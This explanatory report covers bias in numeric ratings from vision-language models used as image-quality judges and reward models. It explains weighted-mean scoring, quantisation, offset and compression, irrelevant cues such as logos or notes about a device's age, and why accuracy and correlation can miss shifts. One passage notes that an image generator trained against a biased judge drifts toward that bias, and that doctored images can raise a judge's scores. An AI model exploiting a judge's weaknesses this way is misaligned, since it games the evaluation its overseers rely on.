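# Measuring bias in the numeric ratings of vision-language models

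## How a vision-language model produces a rating

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It can describe a photograph or, if a user asks, rate how good the photograph looks on a scale from 1 to 10. Bias in such a rating can be hard to see. An irrelevant logo in the corner might raise the rating from 6 to 7, and 7 may be as defensible as 6. The logo's effect might also be too small to change the written number, so it matters how the model produces that number.

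Most vision-language models have three parts. *Language Integration in Fine-Tuning Multimodal Large Language Models for Image-Based Regression* (Jennings, Paikin and colleagues, 2025) describes them for an open model called mPLUG-Owl2. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, a connecting module condenses the list to 64 vectors, and a language model of about seven billion parameters processes these together with the prompt. The language model generates its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a single character. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the simplest setting, it adds the most probable token to the answer and discards the other probabilities.

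### What the ratings are for

Image quality assessment is the attempt to predict how good an image will look to people. Engineers use it to check compression, photo processing and image restoration (You, Cai and colleagues, 2025, *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores*). Aesthetic assessment, a closely related task, concerns whether a photograph is attractive as well as sharp.

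A second use is grading the output of image generators. Researchers call the rating model a judge or, when its score feeds back into the generator, a reward model. A reward model takes a picture and its prompt and returns one number. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes two uses for that number. Developers can generate several pictures and keep the one with the highest score, or they can use reinforcement learning to adjust the generator until it produces higher-scoring pictures. *Unified Thinker* (2026) has a judge give each generated picture 0, 1 or 2 for consistency with the prompt, for realism and for aesthetic quality, and trains on the mean of the three. *WeLM-Image* (2026) uses four separate reward models, for prompt match, aesthetics, text rendering and naturalness. Bias does more damage in training than in evaluation. If a judge adds half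 a point for strong colour, training pushes the generator towards strong colour. Someone who knows a judge's weaknesses can also doctor images to raise its scores.

A third use is in clinical work. The system in *CAS-IQA* (2025) rates the quality of synthetic angiograms (pictures of blood vessels) on a scale from 0 to 100. Other researchers use models to score patients' drawings for signs of impairment.

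### What counts as the right score

To tell whether a rating is too high, we need a reference score to compare it with. For images this is usually a mean opinion score, the average of the ratings that a group of people gave the same image. *Q-SiT* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how organisers collect one. They define a few levels, typically bad, poor, fair, good and excellent, and show the raters examples of each. The raters then pick a level or move a slider, and the organisers convert the answers to numbers and average them. The decimals in a score such as 3.457 come from this averaging.

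An average human rating is a better standard for judging a model when more people contributed to it. About 25 people rated each of the 31,220 photographs in PARA, and five rated each one in the smaller AADB, according to Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026), in *Undertone*. A common benchmark for vision-language judges has only one human rating per item. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, ran three models on it (LLaVA-Critic-7B, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and found that each matched the human score exactly in only 32 to 34 per cent of cases on a five-point scale. Some of that disagreement must come from noise in the human ratings. Their method for estimating error ranges gave ranges 4.5 times narrower for the same judge on a captioning benchmark that pooled several raters. But captioning is also a more uniform task, so the comparison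 does not show how much of the difference comes from pooling.

A mean opinion score also depends on the image collection and the group of raters it came from. You et al. warn that even after scores are rescaled to a common range, images from different collections can have nearly the same score and look very different in quality.

### From text to number

The simplest way to get a rating is to ask for a number and take what the model writes, but models do not always answer with a number. When Zhang and colleagues asked five models, including Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-v1.5, an open question about the image quality of 1,168 photographs, between 97 and 100 per cent of the answers were adjectives. A prompt that demands a number from 1 to 10 solves this, but the model still produces the number as text. *Regression Over Classification* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 7.25, which the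 model writes as four tokens: "7", a point, "2" and "5". Standard training rewards the right token and treats all wrong ones alike, so when the true score is 7, it can penalize an answer of 6 as much as an answer of 0.

*Next Token Is Enough* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when scores have decimals, the standard penalty can be larger for an answer that is closer to the true score. If the true score is 3.99, for example, the penalty can be larger for 4.01 than for 4.99, because 4.01 is off by only 0.02 but has no digits right, while 4.99 is off by a full point but has two of its three digits right. Li and colleagues nonetheless trained Qwen2-VL-7B to write scores this way and found that using two decimal places gave much better results than whole numbers. Zhang and colleagues had earlier concluded that training a model to write raw scores may be a mistake, partly because models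 do worse when a prompt demands a number. Li and colleagues' result is a more direct test of training than this evidence from prompting.

Zhang and colleagues prefer to let the model answer in words. Developers take a collection of rated images, divide the range of scores into five equal bands and label the bands from "bad" to "excellent". On a scale from 1 to 5, the divisions fall at 1.8, 2.6, 3.4 and 4.2. Developers then train the model to produce the right word for each image, and software converts the word into a number, from 1 for "bad" to 5 for "excellent". *Revisiting MLLM Based Image Quality Assessment* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces most current methods back to a system of this kind called Q-Align.

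The method is appealing because it resembles how people rate, but the meaning of the words matters little after training. When Tang and colleagues replaced the five words with "apple", "fog", "tree", "bag" and "car", the correlation with human scores fell only from 0.932 to 0.925. Jennings and colleagues reversed the order of the words on another collection and saw no meaningful change (0.8211 against 0.8213). Both teams trained mPLUG-Owl2, and their results suggest that, at least in that model, the words become arbitrary labels for the five rating levels.

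Neither a single digit nor a single word uses everything the model computed. Before "7" appears, the model has assigned a probability to every possible rating, and one can average over all of them:

weighted mean = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 10 × p(10)

Here p(7) is the probability of the token "7", after rescaling so that the ten probabilities add up to 1. The same formula works for words if each word is assigned a number. The mean can change even when the written answer stays the same. For example, a model might rate a photograph twice, once as it is and once with a logo in the corner. The figures in this example are invented.

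| Score | Probability without the logo | Probability with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| **Most likely score** | **7** | **7** |
| **Weighted mean** | **7.0** | **7.5** |

Anyone who reads only the written number would conclude that the logo had no effect, even though the weighted mean has gone up by half a point. The written number can also exaggerate a change. If the model splits its probability 0.51 to 0.49 between 7 and 8, and a trivial change reverses the split, the written score rises from 7 to 8 while the mean rises by only 0.02.

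The best evidence that these hidden movements are meaningful comes from models that judge text. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o score pairs of answers on a nine-point scale, and in 17 per cent of pairs both answers got the same written score. In 72 per cent of those ties, the weighted mean favoured the answer that people preferred, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Across all their models and settings, the mean beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that scoring from the full distribution usually works better. For images, Jadhav and colleagues compared the two methods in six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on two photograph collections, and the weighted mean agreed better with human rankings in all twelve cases.

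The method's main limit is that some models put nearly all their probability on one score. Kumar and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a single score more than 99 per cent of the probability in 83 per cent of cases, against 43 per cent for Phi-4 and 26 per cent for LLaVA-Critic. On a five-point scale, the remaining one per cent can move the mean at most 0.04 from the written number. The small probabilities still carried information, since a statistical method that took their logarithms as input produced narrower error ranges for Gemini than for the other two models. Asking for an explanation before the score makes the problem worse. In GPT-4o's scores for text, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Wang and colleagues measured an average spread of 0.103 without prior reasoning and 0.039 with it. Some interfaces also do not reveal the probabilities, so researchers can use only the written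 number or the average of many repeated answers.

Developers who can retrain the model can also bypass the text and add an output that produces a number directly. In reward models, this is usually a small network that takes the model's internal state at the last token and returns a score, as *SoliReward* (2025) describes. (Another common design is to ask a yes-or-no question about the picture and use the probability of "yes" as the score.) Ma and colleagues add special score tokens to the vocabulary, compute a weighted mean over them and train on the distance between that mean and the human score, so that small errors are penalized less than large ones. Tang and colleagues give a proof that some regression network can in theory reduce the conversion error to zero, but the proof does not show that training on a few thousand rated photographs will find that network.

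### Coarse scores behind fine decimals

A published table may give a model's average rating as 6.83 even though every rating behind it was a whole number. A judge that writes whole numbers from 1 to 10 has only ten possible answers. The reward in *Unified Thinker*, a mean of three subscores that can each be 0, 1 or 2, has only seven possible values for any one picture. A longer scale does not necessarily reduce ties. When Wang and colleagues replaced their nine-point scale with a 99-point one, the share of ties in written scores rose from 17 to 20 per cent for GPT-4o but fell from 35 to 24 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

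Quantisation error comes from rounding a fine-grained quantity to a few allowed values, and training on words builds it into the labels. Ma and colleagues give an example from AVA, a large collection of photographs rated from 1 to 10, where images with average scores of 1.8 and 3.16 both became "bad" in training, so the labels lost a difference of well over a point. (Five equal bands from 1 to 10 would end "bad" at 2.8, so the bands presumably followed the narrower range of averages in the data.) Near the border between two bands, images with almost the same score can get different labels. You and colleagues show two images with scores of 3.38 and 3.49, of which one counts as "fair" and the other as "good".

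Converting the words back to numbers also distorts the ratings. On the scale from 1 to 5, "bad" covers 1 to 1.8 but is converted to 1, and "excellent" covers 4.2 to 5 but is converted to 5. If scores are spread evenly within each band, a model that always chose the right word would still rate "bad" images 0.4 too low on average and "excellent" images 0.4 too high, and its average error over the whole scale would be 0.30. You et al. measured 0.302 on KonIQ-10k, a collection of about ten thousand photographs. The system in *CAS-IQA* avoids pushing ratings toward the ends of the scale by converting each word to the midpoint of its band.

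At least two methods shrink the error further. You et al. train on shares instead of single words, so that an image near the border counts as partly "fair" and partly "good" in proportion to the spread of human ratings. This reduces the error in the labels to between 0.008 and 0.024 on three collections. Jennings et al. use more slots, and going from 5 to 51 raised their model's rank correlation with human scores on AVA from 0.823 to 0.833.

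That is a small gain for ten times the resolution, probably because correlation is the wrong measure for detecting the benefit. In Ma and colleagues' results on AVA, Q-Align orders the photographs almost as well as their own model, with a rank correlation of 0.822 against 0.833, but its scores are on average 0.934 points away from the human scores, against 0.319 for theirs. Part of that gap may come from the way Q-Align's output was stretched to fit AVA's range, but it would still affect anyone who used the scores themselves and not just the ranking.

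### What kind of scale it is

Statisticians classify scales by what can be done with the numbers. On a nominal scale the values are only names, as with kinds of rock, so one can only ask whether two items are the same. An ordinal scale adds order but not distance, so "good" is better than "fair" by an unknown amount. On an interval scale equal differences mean equal amounts, so the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 7 to 8. Of the three, only an interval scale gives subtraction and averaging a clear meaning. Ratings are at least ordinal, but treating them as interval is mostly an assumption. Zhang and colleagues make this assumption openly when they divide the range into equal bands, reasoning that neighbouring human ratings are typically the same distance apart. Researchers can also try to construct an interval scale with a statistical model. *Toward Scalable Audio Description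 Quality Control* (2026) does this for human raters and 19 vision-language models that graded audio descriptions. It gives each rating two points for matching the expert score, one for missing by a single step and none otherwise, then uses these points to estimate the raters' ability on a logarithmic scale with equal intervals. This scale measures how well a rater agrees with experts, but it doesn't show whether the original rating steps were equal.

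Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, took 360 photographs of rocks from 30 geological categories and had several models rate the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. For GPT-4o, they averaged the 20 most likely answers, weighted by their probabilities. The other models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, ran on software that did not expose probabilities, so each pair got a single whole number.

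GPT-4o's ratings clustered more at the low end of the scale than people's did. The researchers then wrote a second prompt for GPT-4o alone. They told the model to use the full range, lean towards 4 or 5 when unsure, and keep 1 and 2 for rocks that differed in every meaningful way. The prompt ended, "Most ratings should fall somewhere in the middle of the scale." The ratings spread out, but their distribution still did not resemble that of people's ratings. Even a closer match would have been hard to interpret, because the researchers had told the model what the distribution should look like.

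The order of the pairs hardly changed between the two prompts, and the ratings correlated at 0.923. The researchers' main analysis builds a map of the rocks from the rank order of the similarities, and the two prompts gave nearly identical maps. When the researchers used the maps to predict how people sort rocks into categories, the original prompt accounted for 89.1 per cent of the variance and the new one for 89.5 per cent. The skew did no harm because this analysis needed only an ordinal scale. A researcher who counted every pair rated above 5 as a match would probably have got a different number of matches from each prompt.

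## What counts as a magnitude bias

Researchers have no settled name for the kind of bias in which a logo raises a photograph's rating from 7.0 to 7.5. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (Shalankin, 2026) comes close by describing bias in ratings as appearing in "magnitude shifts rather than categorical errors". This report uses "magnitude bias" as a descriptive label for both a systematic shift in ratings caused by a cue and a systematic distortion in how a model uses the scale. A cue is any feature of the image or prompt that should not affect the rating, such as the logo.

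"Magnitude bias" already has a narrower meaning in policy statistics. *Moving beyond the classic difference-in-differences model* (Griffin, Schuler and colleagues, 2020), which compares methods for estimating how state laws affect death rates, uses it for estimates that are too large or too small regardless of sign. If a method estimates true effects of +0.30 and −0.30 as +0.40 and −0.40, the magnitude bias is +0.10. If it estimates them as +0.40 and −0.20, the error is directional bias in the paper's terms. In ratings, the first error resembles a stretched scale and the second a constant offset. This report uses "magnitude bias" for both. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), which concerns models that infer personality traits and other human characteristics, uses "measurement bias" for much the same group of problems. There the term covers scores that bunch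 into too narrow a range or change with irrelevant background.

### The shift and its average

For a single image, the shift is the score with the cue minus the score without it. The bias is the average of these shifts over many images:

shift = score with the cue − score without the cue

bias = sum of the shifts ÷ number of images

One can also average the scores in each condition and then subtract the averages, which gives the same answer as long as both conditions contain the same images. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026) does this for models that judge the sentiment of short sentences shown in coloured text. It counts "positive" as +1, "neutral" as 0 and "negative" as −1, and subtracts the average for black text from the average for each colour scheme. For IDEFICS2-8B, the result ranged from −0.36 to +0.16 across colour schemes. A bias of −0.36 would result if 36 per cent of the labels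 dropped by one step and the rest did not change.

A cue can shift individual ratings even when the average shift is near zero, because shifts in opposite directions cancel. *MM-SystemOneBias* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this clearly for multiple-choice questions about images. When the options were reordered, Qwen3.8-27B changed 24 per cent of its answers, but its accuracy fell by only 0.21 per cent. For ratings, the paper reports the average absolute shift, which measures how far scores move but not in which direction. Noise alone is enough to make this average larger than zero.

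### A simple model of a rating

The different forms of magnitude bias are easier to tell apart with an equation:

score = a + b × quality + g × cue + noise

Here *quality* is the score the image should get, and *cue* is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if not. An unbiased rater has a = 0, b = 1 and g = 0 if quality and score are on the same scale.

Part of this equation comes from research on human raters. According to *Notation for Subject Answer Analysis* (2019), a model published in 2014 treats a viewer's score as the true quality plus that viewer's own bias plus an error. The viewer's bias corresponds to *a*, and even a small one can matter. *Systematic Analysis of Experiment Precision Measures and Methods for Experiments Comparison* (2022) gives typical shifts of 0.25 to 0.75 for paid online raters who score too generously, some to please their employer. The 2014 model leaves out *b* and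 *g*, so it assumes that every viewer uses the full width of the scale and that no cue affects the score.

The table applies each kind of bias to five images on a scale from 0 to 10, with invented numbers and no noise.

| Image | Quality | Offset (a = 1) | Compression (a = 2.5, b = 0.5) | Cue effect (g = 1.5, cue on B and D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
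| D | 6 | 7 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| E | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The offset adds one point to everything, so the order of the images and the gaps between them survive. Compression keeps the order but halves the gaps: E is four points better than A and scores only two points more. Four of the five compressed scores are wrong, yet the errors average zero. (Halving *b* alone would also drag every score towards zero, so *a* has to rise to 2.5 to keep the middle image at 5. This is why *a* can be read as an offset only when *b* is 1.)

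The cue effect changes the order, because B overtakes C and D overtakes E. But if all five images carried the cue, every score would rise by 1.5 and the column would look exactly like an offset. Telling the two apart would require scores for the same images without the cue.

Real cues often have less simple effects than *g* suggests. For example, a number printed on the image may pull scores towards itself rather than push them all in one direction. If a rater averages its own impression with a printed 5, its score is half the quality plus 2.5. This matches the compression column exactly, and the average shift is zero although four of the five scores moved. The ends of the scale also limit shifts, since an image that already scores 10 cannot go any higher. Rounding to whole numbers can hide a small shift or exaggerate it.

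The size of a cue effect may also depend on how uncertain the rater is. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* reports 11 experiments with 3,552 adults, in which a numeric anchor had more influence on people's estimates of larger quantities. The proposed explanation is that larger quantities are harder to judge precisely, so a wider range of answers seems plausible and the anchor can shift estimates further. If vision-language models behave similarly, a value of *g* measured on easy images will be too low for hard ones.

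### Random and categorical errors

Noise has no preferred direction, so averaging repeated ratings reduces it. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 independent ratings has a standard deviation of 0.1, but an offset of one point is still one point. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) criticises model rankings because, with a biased judge, more comparisons only narrow the error range around the wrong value.

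Some errors fall between noise and bias. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve language models each scored 977 school essays three times. Differences between repeats made up 7.8 per cent of the variance in the scores, and differences in the judges' overall harshness 16.7 per cent. Another 14.3 per cent came from judges that consistently scored particular essays higher or lower than the other judges did. This kind of error remains when a judge rates the same essay again but averages out over many essays, so it counts as noise when measuring a judge's overall bias.

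Errors on a rating scale have a size and a direction, unlike categorical errors such as calling a cat a dog. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models score patients' drawings of a clock from 0 to 5, and they note that giving a 4 instead of a 5 matters far less than giving a 1 instead of a 5. GPT-5 came within one point of the human score for 92 per cent of the drawings. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Each of these errors is only one point, but together they compress the scores toward the middle of the scale.

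Some of that pattern is unavoidable, because a drawing that deserves a 0 can only be misjudged by scoring it too high. But a specialised model that Zhang and colleagues trained on clock drawings faced the same limit, and 25.6 per cent of its scores were wrong in the direction of the middle, compared with 34.0 per cent of GPT-5's.

### What one can show without reference scores

A cue effect can be measured without knowing what any image deserves. With noise₁ and noise₂ standing for the noise in the two ratings, the equation gives:

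with the cue: a + b × quality + g + noise₁

without the cue: a + b × quality + noise₂

difference: g + noise₁ − noise₂

The image's quality and the rater's offset and compression all cancel. Shalankin used this approach with 700 street photographs that no person had rated, comparing models' scores for visual appeal with and without a number printed on the picture. Shalankin notes that researchers can show that scores are open to manipulation whether or not they are valid measures of quality. The cancellation assumes that the cue does not change *b*. If it does, the average shift is still real, but it will differ between a collection of good images and a collection of bad ones.

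Offset and compression do not cancel out in this way. If a model gives five photographs an average of 8, it may be generous or the photographs may be good. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in people who rate video. Adding any constant to the true quality of every video and subtracting it from every viewer's bias leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so no amount of data from those viewers can show which version is right. The paper resolves this by requiring the viewers' biases to average zero, which amounts to assuming that the group as a whole is right.

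The same problem affects *b*. A model whose scores all lie between 4 and 6 may be compressing the scale, or it may have rated only mediocre pictures.

Even without human scores, several raters can be compared with each other. The average scores of Sunkavalli's twelve judges differed by up to 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and that gap was the same whether the judges were measured against human scores or against their own common average. Such a comparison shows which judges are harsher than others, but human scores are needed to tell whether any of them is too harsh.

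Reference scores contain noise, which can make even a perfect rater appear to compress the scale. An image with a very high human score probably got there partly by luck, for instance because it happened to get generous raters. A perfect rater would score it somewhat lower and, for the same reason, would score the lowest images somewhat higher. To guard against this, Sunkavalli used English essays that two people had marked independently, sorted them by one person's marks, and compared the judges' scores with the other person's. Compression was clear in two of the four sets of essays, absent in one and reversed in another.

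### From a shift to a bias

To call a shift a bias, one needs three premises:

1. The two inputs differ only in the cue.
2. The cue is irrelevant to the question the model has to answer.
3. The shift is larger than noise could explain.

An effect on a rating is a bias only if the cue that caused it is irrelevant to what the rating is supposed to measure. If nothing but the cue differs and noise cannot account for the shift, then the cue caused it. But no experiment can establish by itself that the cue is irrelevant, because that depends on the purpose of the rating. For example, when Shalankin blurred the street photographs until they were almost unrecognisable, Qwen3-VL-4B's scores fell by 2.15 points on average. The blur caused the fall, but this is not a bias, because a rating of visual appeal should respond to blur.

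A study of medical images is a good test of this premise. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) asked 16 open models to rate the quality of images from 1 to 5. They then repeated the request with the same images but added a sentence, in one version telling the model that the image came from an old device. They define a textual bias as context from outside the image that influences the score but is irrelevant to the image's actual quality.

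They also concede that the age of equipment may correlate with image quality. At one point they say the bias is giving this context more weight than the visual evidence supports, which would allow a small change in the score. But when they measure bias, they count any change in the score. Choosing between these standards requires deciding whether the note about the device is legitimate evidence.

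### The case for using the context

A Bayesian rater combines what it sees with what it already expects, and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. Suppose that medical images in general average 3.5, that images from old devices average 3, and that this particular image looks like a 4. If the rater can see the image clearly, the look might get 90 per cent of the weight:

without the note: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 3.95

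with the note: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.90

If the image is hard to judge and the look gets only half the weight, the ratings are 3.75 and 3.50. The note lowers the rating in both cases, and if the assumed averages are right, using it makes the ratings more accurate on average. (This rater also compresses the scale, since it pulls every score towards what it expected, so compression is not always a mistake either.)

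Forensic scientists have a similar dispute about what an examiner should know before comparing evidence such as fingerprints. *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015) discusses what to do when information that might bias an examiner would also make the conclusion more accurate. It points out that statisticians often accept a biased method because its estimates tend to be closer to the truth.

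### The case against

The Bayesian argument works best if the question is how good an image from this source is likely to be. If the question is how good the visible image is, the picture already contains everything that determines the answer, so someone who could see it perfectly would learn nothing from the note. The note might still help a model with a weak image encoder, because the model's estimate of the picture's sharpness may be uncertain. But if the model is instructed to judge only the visible image, it should express that uncertainty without lowering the ratings of images from old equipment.

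The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* likewise holds that human examiners should rely solely on information relevant to their task. Rating models should follow the same rule for practical reasons. A hospital might use a model to check whether its old scanners still produce acceptable images. If the model lowers its scores whenever it reads that a scanner is old, the hospital will conclude that old scanners produce worse images even if they do not. Users who already know a scanner's age can also account for it themselves, and if the model has already done so, they will count the same evidence twice.

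The size of the shift also matters. In Ouaari and colleagues' experiment, the note about an old device lowered scores by 14.7 per cent on average, or about half a point. A Bayesian rater that gives 90 per cent of the weight to what it sees in the image would move that far only if it expected images from old devices to be almost five points worse than others, which is more than the scale's four-point range. If it gave the image half the weight, an expected gap of one point would be enough. But the images were uncorrupted, and a model that gives such an image only half the weight is a poor judge of images.

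The prompt asked for "the quality of the images" without telling the models to consider only what was visible, and it introduced the device with the words "Note that". A cooperative reader could reasonably conclude that the device's age was supposed to matter. The experiment therefore shows that the note changed the scores, probably by more than it should have, but it does not show whether the models would follow an instruction to ignore the note. A prompt that explicitly restricted the rating to the visible image would test that.

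The skill of the person who took the image raises the same problem. Ouaari and colleagues compare a world-renowned expert with a medical student and claim that skill has no direct relationship with technical quality. That is hard to accept, because a student may position the patient badly or fail to notice that the image is out of focus. Skill is better treated like the age of the device, as irrelevant only if the question is limited to the visible image.

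The race of the person who took the image is a much clearer case. Other versions of the prompt attributed the image to a white doctor or a black doctor, and race has no plausible direct effect on how sharp an X-ray is. Race could still correlate with sharpness indirectly, for example if black doctors worked more often in hospitals with old equipment, but then the equipment would cause the difference. Using race as a stand-in for equipment would penalize good images because of who took them, and most people would reject that even if it made the average rating slightly more accurate. A difference in ratings between these two prompts would count as bias under either reading of the question.

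The comparison between the two doctors also better supports the premise that the inputs differ only in the cue, because the prompts about a white doctor and a black doctor differ in one word. The prompt about the old device differs from the original prompt both in having an extra sentence and in what that sentence says. For equipment, the closest equivalent is to compare the prompt about the old device with the prompt about a high-tech one.

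## Why accuracy, success rates and correlations can miss a shift

Counting wrong answers is a good way to find a bias strong enough to cause them. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, using slightly altered images of familiar things. They gave dogs a fifth leg, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and removed single pieces from chessboards, then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

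The five models in the main test were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unaltered images correctly, but their average accuracy on the altered ones was 17.05 per cent. One of the seven tasks raised that average because it consisted of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Without that task, the average is 11.4 per cent.

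Vo and colleagues also wrote down in advance which wrong answer prior knowledge would produce, such as four legs for a five-legged dog. The models gave that answer 75.70 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the background from the images, this share fell to 35.12 per cent and accuracy rose to 38.14 per cent. The models' image encoders do not seem to cause these errors, at least for legs, because a simple classifier that used only the encoders' output got the leg-counting task right 95.26 per cent of the time.

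Accuracy works here because each question has one exact answer and the familiar number is at least one whole unit away from it. But accuracy measures only whether the familiar number replaced the correct one. A model that gave "5" a probability of 0.55 and "4" a probability of 0.45 would be marked fully correct on the dog, despite a strong pull towards four. Accuracy also doesn't change when the pull gets stronger on an answer that is already wrong. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name on the altered images, accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points, which may understate the effect because most answers were already wrong.

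Shalankin reviewed earlier research on how text inside images affects vision-language models and found that all of it used discrete measures, such as classification, question answering and success rates. Applying such a measure to a rating usually requires choosing a cut-off and turning each score into a pass or a fail, which can discard most of the information about a shift.

### How many decisions a shift changes

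Suppose a company keeps every image that a model scores at 5 or higher, and a logo lowers all scores by 0.5. An image that scored 8 now scores 7.5 and still passes, and one that scored 4 now scores 3.5 and still fails. The only decisions that change are those for images that originally scored at least 5 but less than 5.5. For a cut-off *c* and a downward shift of size *d*:

share of changed decisions = share of images with original scores between c and c + d

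≈ density of scores near the cut-off × d

The density is the share of images per point of the scale. If it is 20 per cent per point near the cut-off, a shift of half a point changes about 10 per cent of decisions. The same shift changes almost no decisions if very few images score near the cut-off.

For scores that follow a normal distribution, one can calculate the share exactly. Take a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so that the logo lowers the mean to 6.0. The pass rate is Φ((mean − c) ÷ 1.2), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. At a cut-off of 5:

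without the logo: Φ(1.25) = 89.44 per cent

with the logo: Φ(0.83) = 79.77 per cent

The table repeats the calculation for two lower cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Pass rate without the logo | Pass rate with the logo | Fall in points | Images needed to expect six changed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.44% | 79.77% | 9.67 | about 60 |
| 4 | 98.14% | 95.22% | 2.92 | about 200 |
| 3 | 99.82% | 99.38% | 0.44 | about 1,350 |

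Six is a useful benchmark because it is the smallest number of changed decisions that can pass a simple significance test at the usual 5 per cent limit. If changes in either direction were equally likely, six changes would all go the same way 3.1 per cent of the time, and five would do so 6.3 per cent of the time. A researcher who tested 200 images with a cut-off of 3 would expect about one changed decision, and might well report that the logo had no effect.

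In this example, every score falls by half a point, but at most 16.5 per cent of decisions change at any cut-off. That maximum occurs at a cut-off of 6.25, where many of the scores are concentrated.

These figures assume that each image is rated both with and without the logo. If the two conditions contain different images, differences in image quality make the shift harder to detect. A researcher who compares average scores then needs about 90 images in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. For the same chance, comparing pass rates takes about 215 images in each condition at a cut-off of 5 and about 3,200 at a cut-off of 3.

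Medical statisticians also face this problem, because doctors often reduce a blood test result to "normal" or "abnormal". In *Improving analysis practice of continuous adverse event outcomes in randomised controlled trials*, Chis Ster, Phillips and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a small trial of the asthma drug mepolizumab. Haemoglobin was on average 8.18 grams per litre lower in patients on the drug than in patients on a placebo, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.01). But when they used the same blood samples to compare the numbers of patients with abnormally low haemoglobin, 8 of 66 against 4 of 62, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.37).

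Birthweight is a closer match to the worked example. Sauzet, Ofuya and Peacock (2015), in *Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed*, compared 494 babies of smokers with 983 babies of non-smokers. The smokers' babies were 184 grams lighter on average, or about 0.42 standard deviations, the same relative size as half a point in the example. Doctors call a baby's weight low if it is under 2,500 grams, which is far down the distribution. By the researchers' estimate, the difference raised the share of low-weight babies by only 2.5 percentage points. (They got this number from the same kind of normal-curve calculation, so it illustrates the formula but does not test it.)

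A pass rate is still worth reporting if the decision is what matters. A hospital that rejects scans rated below 3 might reasonably care only about the 0.44 points. But the pass rate is a poor measure of bias because it mixes the size of the shift with the position of the cut-off. *A distributional approach to obtain adjusted comparisons of proportions* warns that the choice of cut-off affects both the chance of detecting a difference and its apparent size. In the table, the effect of the same logo differs by a factor of 22 between cut-offs of 5 and 3.

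### How a shift can raise accuracy

The pass rate, the measure used so far, at least moves in the same direction as the shift. Accuracy compares each decision with the correct one, so a shift can raise or lower it.

Suppose the company tests 1,000 images with a cut-off of 5. The logo turns 97 passes into fails. If human raters would have failed 60 of those images and passed the other 37, the logo has corrected 60 decisions and spoiled 37:

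change in accuracy = (60 − 37) ÷ 1,000 = +2.3 percentage points

This can easily happen if the model was too generous to start with, because many of the images just above the cut-off then belong below it. If the logo corrects as many decisions as it spoils, accuracy does not change. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the logo was harmless or even useful. But the company would be judging images with the logo by a stricter standard than images without it, and the 60 corrections to other images do not help a photographer whose good picture failed because of the logo.

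### Why correlations do not change

Researchers who keep the numeric ratings often validate a model by correlating its scores with human scores. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. With *x* for the human score, *y* for the model's score and a bar for an average, it is:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Now replace every model score *y* with *a + by*, where *b* is positive. The average becomes *a + bȳ*, so each score's distance from the average becomes:

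(a + byᵢ) − (a + bȳ) = b(yᵢ − ȳ)

The offset *a* has dropped out. The factor *b* multiplies the top of the fraction and also the bottom, since the square root of b² is b. It therefore cancels, and *r* stays the same.

Spearman correlation uses the ranks of the scores instead of the scores themselves. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, keeps the images in the same order, so the correlation does not change. The same is true of any other distortion that preserves the order, such as compressing the range of scores above 8.

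In the earlier example with five images, the offset scores and the compressed scores both have a correlation of 1 with the true quality by either measure.

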